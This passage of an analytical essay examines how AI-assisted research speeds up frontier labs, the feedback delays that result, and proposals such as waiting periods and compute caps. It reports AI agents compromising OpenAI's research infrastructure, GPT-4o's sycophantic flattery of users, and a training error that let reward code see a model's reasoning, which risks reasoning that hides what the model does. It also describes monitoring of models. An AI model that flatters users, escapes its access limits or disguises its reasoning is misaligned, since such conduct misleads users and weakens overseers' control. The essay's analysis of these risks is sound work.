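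METR published that view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons on its software tasks. At that rate, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled over that period. Anthropic knew the private figures much earlier, but anyone outside the company who wanted to act when Anthropic reached the threshold would have faced the full delay.

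### Google's steadier record

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

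The company's position may be changing. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark is a judgement, unlike the October finding, which rests on measurements, but it is newer and may reflect later models.

Google's and Anthropic's results can both be right. The companies use different indexes, may have automated different parts of the work, and may have started from different speeds. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would bring the two results closer together. Google's record shows that agents can write most of a company's code without measurably changing how fast its models improve. The number of decisions awaiting feedback may still have risen. If agents made many more changes without producing more progress, those changes may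 have been harmless, useless or cancelled out by other problems.

### Computing power as a brake

The most serious objection to the idea that decisions will outrun results is that computing power is scarce. If every decision needs an experiment and every experiment needs processors, agents can't decide faster than the processors produce results. AI researchers raised this objection in 2025 interviews with the research organisation Forethought, and OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

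Let *B* be the processor-hours available for experiments each week and *c* the processor-hours that one experiment uses. If each decision rests on at least one experiment, then

decision rate ≤ *B*/*c*

A laboratory that has 10,000 processor-hours a week and needs 100 for each experiment can test at most 100 decisions a week. If its agents produce 1,000 ideas a week, 900 of those ideas have to wait. Faster thinking then improves the choice of experiments but doesn't increase the number of decisions tested each week.

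But the laboratory chooses *c*. It could give each of the 1,000 ideas 10 processor-hours instead, by using smaller models, shorter runs or fewer repetitions. The decision rate would rise tenfold on the same hardware, but each decision would rest on weaker evidence. If staff rely on one run per idea instead of averaging ten, the random error grows by a factor of about 3.2. If they shrink the model instead, they have to extrapolate further to full size. Changes to ordinary code often need almost no processor time, so the limit hardly affects them.

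Scarce compute also restricts validation. If a company has enough compute for one large training run every twelve weeks and its agents start making ten times as many changes, each run has to test ten times as many at once, which makes it harder to trace a bad result to its cause. Scarce compute therefore slows decisions that need large experiments, but it can widen the gap between decisions and feedback when the company approves changes after only small experiments.

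Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must work to double the pace of progress despite this constraint. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on better algorithms, which make each unit of compute go further. In a growth rate, the two contributions add up. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing as before, then algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

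½ + 3 × ½ = 2

If algorithms supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, including over AI's share, Cotra works with a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour *L* and compute for experiments *C*. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(*L* · *C*)

With *C* unchanged, increasing discovery by a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra roughly estimates 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

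If that is right, ten times as much research labour shares the same experimental compute, and the average piece of work gets about a tenth of the compute it used to. A laboratory would be most tempted to shrink its tests under these conditions. Cotra stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect there. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. In the same model, agents worth exactly 30% of the compute multiply labour by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and agents worth exactly 40% of the headcount multiply it by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. These figures are fairly close to each other and far below 10. The companies differ, and researchers answering such a question probably don't have a formula in mind. Losing compute may also do more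 harm to a team that uses agents than to one that doesn't. Still, the tenfold figure depends on a chain of assumptions, and the survey doesn't support it.

### Ordinary software teams

AI companies release few figures on how often their changes fail, but such figures exist for the wider software industry. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause trouble. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of work delivered and a 7.2% fall in the stability of delivery. The 2025 edition, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on nearly 5,000 respondents and found that teams using more AI now delivered more work, but their delivery was still less stable.

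DORA uses "instability" to mean that a larger share of releases fail and need urgent repair or unplanned rework. In control theory, the word means growing swings. A team can have many failed releases for years and repair each one promptly without ever coming near such swings.

One explanation in the 2024 report fits the theory of late feedback fairly well. AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, so teams may put more changes into each release. If every change has a 1% chance of breaking a release, a release with 10 changes fails about 10% of the time and one with 50 changes fails about 39% of the time. Finding the faulty change among 50 takes about six tests, because each test can rule out half of the remaining changes. For ordinary software that might take an hour. If each test were a twelve-week training run and the runs had to be done one at a time, the search would take 72 weeks.

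The survey can't show that AI caused the failures. Teams already under pressure to deliver may have adopted AI sooner, and the same pressure would have made them less careful. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and heavy AI users may be more alert to its mistakes. DORA interprets the results as AI amplifying a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so that without strong automated tests and fast feedback, more changes lead to more instability. That is plausible, and it matches the simulation of 100 tasks in which a faster team had more hidden errors at the same error rate. But establishing it would require a randomised trial, and DORA measured whole teams' habits, not the delay in their feedback.

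### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one error that its tests missed. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, about two days after the release, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the fault was removed about four days after the release.

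In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its standard tests of a model update looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the good test results and user response despite the testers' concerns.

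The fast proxies failed together because they measured similar things. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so the same preference that distorted the training could also make the trial with users look successful. Repeating the trial would have produced the same result. Chen and colleagues' research agents were better protected against this kind of error because they had to satisfy several different tests at once.

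The update also combined the new reward with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have been enough to cause the problem. The theory of coupled feedback loops would predict this kind of interaction, although the case shows only a harmful combination, not swings that grow over time.

OpenAI discovered the problem two days after release. The full feedback delay was longer, because it began when somebody decided to add the new reward, and OpenAI has not published that date. Little seems to have been built on the update. No later model is known to have depended on it, the old version was intact, and OpenAI could restore it within a day. But a very large number of people had already used the faulty model, and OpenAI could not take back the advice the model had given them.

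In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and about a week later OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer. This looks a little like over-correction, but the complaints had other causes too, such as the sudden loss of a familiar model, and one reversal is too few to count as an oscillation. The second correction was also small and quick, as corrections in a stable feedback loop are.

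### Reasoning exposed to the reward code

Anthropic took longer to discover its defect. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company's staff and software check that reasoning for signs of deception or other bad intentions. These checks are useful only if the reasoning is candid. During reinforcement learning, a program called the reward code scores each attempt at a task. If the reward code has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, regardless of what the model is actually doing. Anthropic therefore meant to hide the reasoning from the reward code.

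On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single scored attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much it had changed the models' reasoning.

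Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. The public learned of the error 61 days after the first affected model came out. The error was older than that because it happened during training, and Anthropic may have discovered it some time before disclosing it. These dates don't give the exact feedback delay, but the error lasted long enough to enter the training of three models.

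Other research also relied on the affected models. Anthropic's project on supervising strong models with weaker ones used nine copies of Opus 4.6 as research agents. There is no evidence that the error spoiled their results, which the researchers checked by other means. But a model can quickly become a tool for further research, so a fault in its training can affect work where nobody would look for it.

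An ordinary code test could in principle have caught this mistake in minutes by checking whether the reward code received the reasoning. The long delay came from a missing test, not from the length of a training run. But to properly measure how the mistake affected the models, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without it, and would still have to judge how candid each model's reasoning was.

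The error may also have made later errors harder to find. If it led the models to write more acceptable reasoning, people who read that reasoning would miss more of what the models did. In the rework cycle, this would lengthen the average time to discovery for other faults. The GPT-4o update had no such effect, since users could see the flattery.

Anthropic also could not undo the error by going back one version. OpenAI had an unaffected model ready, but by April the fault was in Anthropic's two most recent general releases as well as the new model. Removing it would have meant repeating part of the training and any work that depended on it.

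### The missing delay

These two cases are the clearest public examples, but they are a poor sample. OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose these faults only because somebody had found them, so faults that are found quickly are overrepresented. The cases also don't show a trend, because nobody knows how many similar errors earlier, slower teams made.

No leading AI company appears to have published the usual time between a design decision and its validation. OpenAI's September account covers agent hours, experiments, success rates and the effect of new restrictions on training, but not this delay. It also reports that the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July and paused some training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but it does not give the date the agents' activity began.

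Figures on pace that leave out the delay can't show whether a laboratory is close to instability. Two laboratories might each make 100 decisions while waiting for a result. In the first, each decision removes 0.3% of the reported error, and the error shrinks smoothly. In the second, each decision removes 2%, which is above the stability limit of about 1.6%, and the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. Both would publish the same number of decisions and experiments, and the same share of code written by agents.

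An index of overall ability wouldn't show the difference either. Suppose a company's models refuse 2% of harmless requests in one generation, 12% in the next and 1% in the one after. If the index measures only mathematics and programming, it can rise smoothly across all three generations. Hidden errors may also make progress look faster for a while, as they do in engineering projects that count faulty work as finished.

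The companies probably already hold better evidence. To test its automated reviewer on past incidents, Anthropic presumably had to match each bug with the change that introduced it, so it could publish how many days passed before each bug was found. METR's team saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score. Comparing such forecasts with the finished model's scores would show how well small experiments predict large ones, and therefore how reliable decisions based on small experiments are before the large run ends.

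## Waiting periods and other ways to match pace to feedback

A laboratory that knew its feedback delay could match its pace to it in any of five ways. It could have fewer decisions awaiting feedback at once, take smaller steps, get answers sooner, forecast the answers better while it waits, or make mistakes easier to reverse. In late 2026, most of the public argument was about one remedy, a mandatory wait before a new model may help build the next one.

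### Five quantities to change

A laboratory can cap the number of decisions awaiting feedback, as many software teams cap unfinished work. By Little's law, a cap of 60 and a delay of 12 weeks allow five new decisions a week on average, however fast the laboratory's agents work. The cap fails when people get round it, for instance by bundling ten changes into one decision or declaring a change validated after a quick test. Counting every bug fix toward the cap also does harm, because it delays work that tests can settle in minutes. Somebody has to judge which decisions need slow evidence, and it is easy to misjudge a small change, such as a few lines of code that filter training data.

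Staged release makes the steps smaller by giving a new model to a small share of users first and widening the group if nothing goes wrong. Suppose one user in a million reports a certain fault each day, and staff need 20 reports to see a pattern. If 100 million people have the model, the reports arrive within about five hours. If 5 million have it, they take four days. Either way, people use the faulty model for a combined 20 million days before staff notice. The smaller release helps afterwards, because only 5 million people still have the faulty model while staff restore the old one. Staged release therefore helps most when a fault takes a long time to repair, or when a few testers can spot it without waiting for complaints.

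Continuous testing by AI can shorten the feedback delay itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI is also developing automation that uses its own models to continuously attack its research systems.

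Such tests find only faults that already show in what a model does or computes, and they don't make the results of a long training run arrive sooner. Some also rely on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says is becoming less dependable as evidence (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Developers can use a forecast until the actual result arrives, as in the Smith predictor. For a large training run, they can train small models of increasing size and extend the trend. Suppose a laboratory measures a change at two sizes, one ten times the other, and extends the line to a model a hundred times larger than the second. If each measurement has an independent random error of one point, the forecast has an error of about 3.6 points, and more if the true trend is not a straight line. OpenAI used small runs in a similar way in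 August 2026, when it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller ones had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and its safeguards.

An accurate forecast of a score can also mislead if the score is a poor measure of real value. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes transfer, the share of a small-scale gain that survives in a large run, from validity, which is how well the measured gain matches real value. If 60% of a ten-point gain transfers and half of that has real value, three points remain. Every large run gives feedback on transfer, so agents can learn to predict it. Validity is harder to learn because it depends on real use. If AI judgement of validity improves at a sixth of the speed of its judgement of transfer, the model's date for AI able to do nearly all white-collar work is February 2029. If both improve equally fast, the date is June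 2027. These dates are speculative, but the 20-month gap suggests that a shortage of good feedback could itself slow progress considerably.

Keeping checkpoints, or saved copies of a model from different stages of its training, makes decisions easier to reverse. The checkpoints have to go back further than the longest feedback delay, or the oldest copy may already contain the fault. Restoring an old model also doesn't remove the code, training data and test results that the faulty model produced in the meantime. To undo those too, a company needs a record of which model produced what, and the faulty model may have produced most of its recent code.

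### The 60-to-90-day proposal and Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes this as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. He offers a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two ends.

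*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal for a waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency would have discretion "to increase it substantially". Until the period ended, no company could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. In a passage quoted by Häggström, the company pledges not to use "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company can use the model for safety and security work from the start, and that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic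 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition includes no measure of progress, so outsiders can't tell what would trigger an extension. The company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is moving over 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security.

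Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. The large run would have tested earlier decisions, so postponing it delays feedback on them. If staff kept making five slow-feedback decisions a week, a six-week postponement would add 30 to the number awaiting feedback. Moving capability researchers to other work reduces that number, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show the net effect.

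The two sets of conditions also don't define when a model counts as trained, which matters because developers can keep adjusting a model for months. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a stricter rule, under which the developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, but could still train the same weights further.

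The suggested rule would cover a model family once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Without that comparison, a company could make ten small improvements, each too slight to count as "significantly greater", and never wait. The wait might have to grow because some faults, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents, take longer to bring out in stronger models.

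### A defect that takes 180 days to appear

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0, and the model has a defect that no one discovers until day 180. Building the next model takes 60 days and requires the newest model's help, so each generation inherits the defect. The waiting period comes before each build.

| Wait | Time per generation | Later generations finished by day 180 |
|---|---|---|
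| None | 60 days | 3 |
| 14 days | 74 days | 2 |
| 75 days | 135 days | 1 |

The 75-day wait is the middle of Amodei's range, and either end of the range would give the same count. The difference between three and two is partly rounding, because with no wait the third generation finishes exactly on day 180, so even a one-day wait would reduce the count to two. The count falls to one when the wait exceeds 30 days, and to zero when it exceeds 120. In each case, another generation may be half built when the defect is discovered.

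A fixed wait has a larger effect if agents speed up the building. If a generation takes 30 days instead of 60, six generations inherit the defect when there is no wait, four do with a 14-day wait, and still only one does with a 75-day wait. A company that waits 75 days each time can't complete more than four full cycles a year, however fast it builds. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod", quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

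These results depend on the defect coming to light after 180 calendar days whatever the company does, for example because customers or outside researchers are using the model throughout. Suppose instead that the defect consists of subtle mistakes in the research code the model writes, and appears only after 180 days of work on successors. Waiting without testing then only delays the discovery, because nobody learns anything about the defect during the wait, and the company still completes three generations before finding it.

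Testing during the wait can give much better results than the table shows. If a thorough examination would expose the defect in ten days, a 14-day wait is long enough to catch it before any successor inherits it. A 14-day wait would be too short for a 40-day examination, but a 75-day wait would be ample. METR's typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, so Anthropic's wait allows about one round of such testing and hardly any time to act on the results.

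A waiting period also does nothing about faults that don't pass from one model to another. The error that exposed reasoning to Anthropic's reward code affected the training of three models. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it came from the training process and not from an earlier model's help, so delaying the use of each new model would not have removed it.

### How much a wait would slow progress

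The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much the waits would delay future capabilities. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

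Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays add up over several generations, but slowly, because research continues with the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one. Since both analyses rely on the same group's model, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

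Postponing the training run had even less effect. Lifland estimates the effect at two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Such a small effect is plausible if small experiments keep producing improvements that the run can use when it starts.

Some of the same forecasters favour a limit on computing instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of each company's computing from January 2027 would delay an explosive rise in AI ability by a year, though they consider the cap insufficient by itself. A cap would slow research at once, whereas a waiting period has no effect until a new model is ready. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics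 allowed.

Unlike a waiting period, a cap on computing can weaken feedback, because a laboratory short of computing may shrink its tests instead of making fewer decisions. A cap would work better if large validation runs had a separate allowance.

Any of these rules would require someone to check how companies use their processors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade a restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored processors. He proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing and that independent auditors verify the reports. These checks would also apply to waiting periods as well as caps, since a company could otherwise secretly use a new model on the first day of the wait.

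### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

OpenAI has published figures on the effects of restricting its own research. In July 2026, it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the container service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. According to OpenAI, most of the computing still used for Astra, its strongest new model class, went to testing the new safeguards until 6 August.

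On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to tighter security rules for that model alone. In the following week, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allotment for other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages imply that Astra's share of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter before the new rules to about a tenth afterwards. Total computing in those workloads fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the computing had moved rather than stopped. OpenAI largely agrees, and says that discussions of pacing should also consider what companies do with computing they can no longer use as planned.

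Total training fell during the first stage of the pause, the July shutdown, which restricted a service that much of the research depended on. The August rules that followed restricted one model, and researchers switched to others. A waiting period, like the August rules, restricts one model and leaves the rest available. The OpenAI figures therefore support Gould and Bostock's assumption that research would carry on with older models, although they cover only one week at one company.

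Whether the switch did any harm depends on what the researchers did with the other models. Experiments on a weaker model can validate decisions about that model quite quickly. But if the experiments were meant to prepare changes for Astra, they added decisions that nobody could test on Astra until the rules allowed it. OpenAI's figures don't separate these two uses. The restrictions didn't hold GPT-6 Astra back for long, since OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after tightening the rules.

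### The dispute over pacing

Häggström considers Anthropic's wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can control, waiting 14 days each time delays that AI by 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

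Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that even a limited delay gives researchers time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Lifland partly agrees, calling the 14-day wait non-negligible and welcoming the practice it gives. They disagree more about the purpose of the wait than about its length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Amodei has to assume that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is right, a few weeks of good testing per model could help a lot, but no wait of this length will be enough if safety depends on discoveries that are years away.

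Competition is the main reason Anthropic gives for not waiting longer on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. If each generation takes 60 days, as in the illustration, a company that adds a 14-day wait to each would complete about five generations a year, while a rival that doesn't wait would complete six. This comparison overstates the loss because the waiting company could keep working with its previous model.

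A law would remove the problem between American companies but not between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its AI computing capacity is about nine times China's, an advantage that matters more than a lead of a few months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. These arguments support a wait of a few months. They don't cover a slowdown of many years, which Lifland himself thinks would probably require an agreement with China.

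David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to protect themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trent made a similar charge in September in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), writing that the word "frontier" works like a moat. Supporters can reply that the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would face none of its requirements. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they comply with the law.

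How far the waiting rule favours incumbents depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and challengers can catch up in the meantime. If it is with the company's own previous model, a challenger also has to wait after each significant advance, which would help preserve the leader's position. The plan's mandatory tests and audits could burden challengers under either reading, because their fixed costs weigh more on a smaller company.

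Delay also postpones whatever good AI does. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause might even be permanent in practice, because AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks halting and resuming later would be a blunder, but distinguishes this from pacing, which means choosing a speed and changing it as conditions require.

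The waiting rule limits how a company uses its new model in research, but doesn't prevent it from selling the model to customers. A hospital could use a new model on the day of its release, and its only loss would be that later models arrived a few weeks or months late. Anthropic's separate pause on releasing new frontier models, which is meant to last until it has better filters against misuse, is a more direct loss for customers. Pachocki considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for speed, but Anthropic's wait exempts security work.

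Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether extra safety requires slower research. In the paper's economic model, a laboratory divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Slowing capability research as well lowers either result by at most one more percentage point. The percentages depend on assumptions about how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured, and customers would get poorer service in the meantime.
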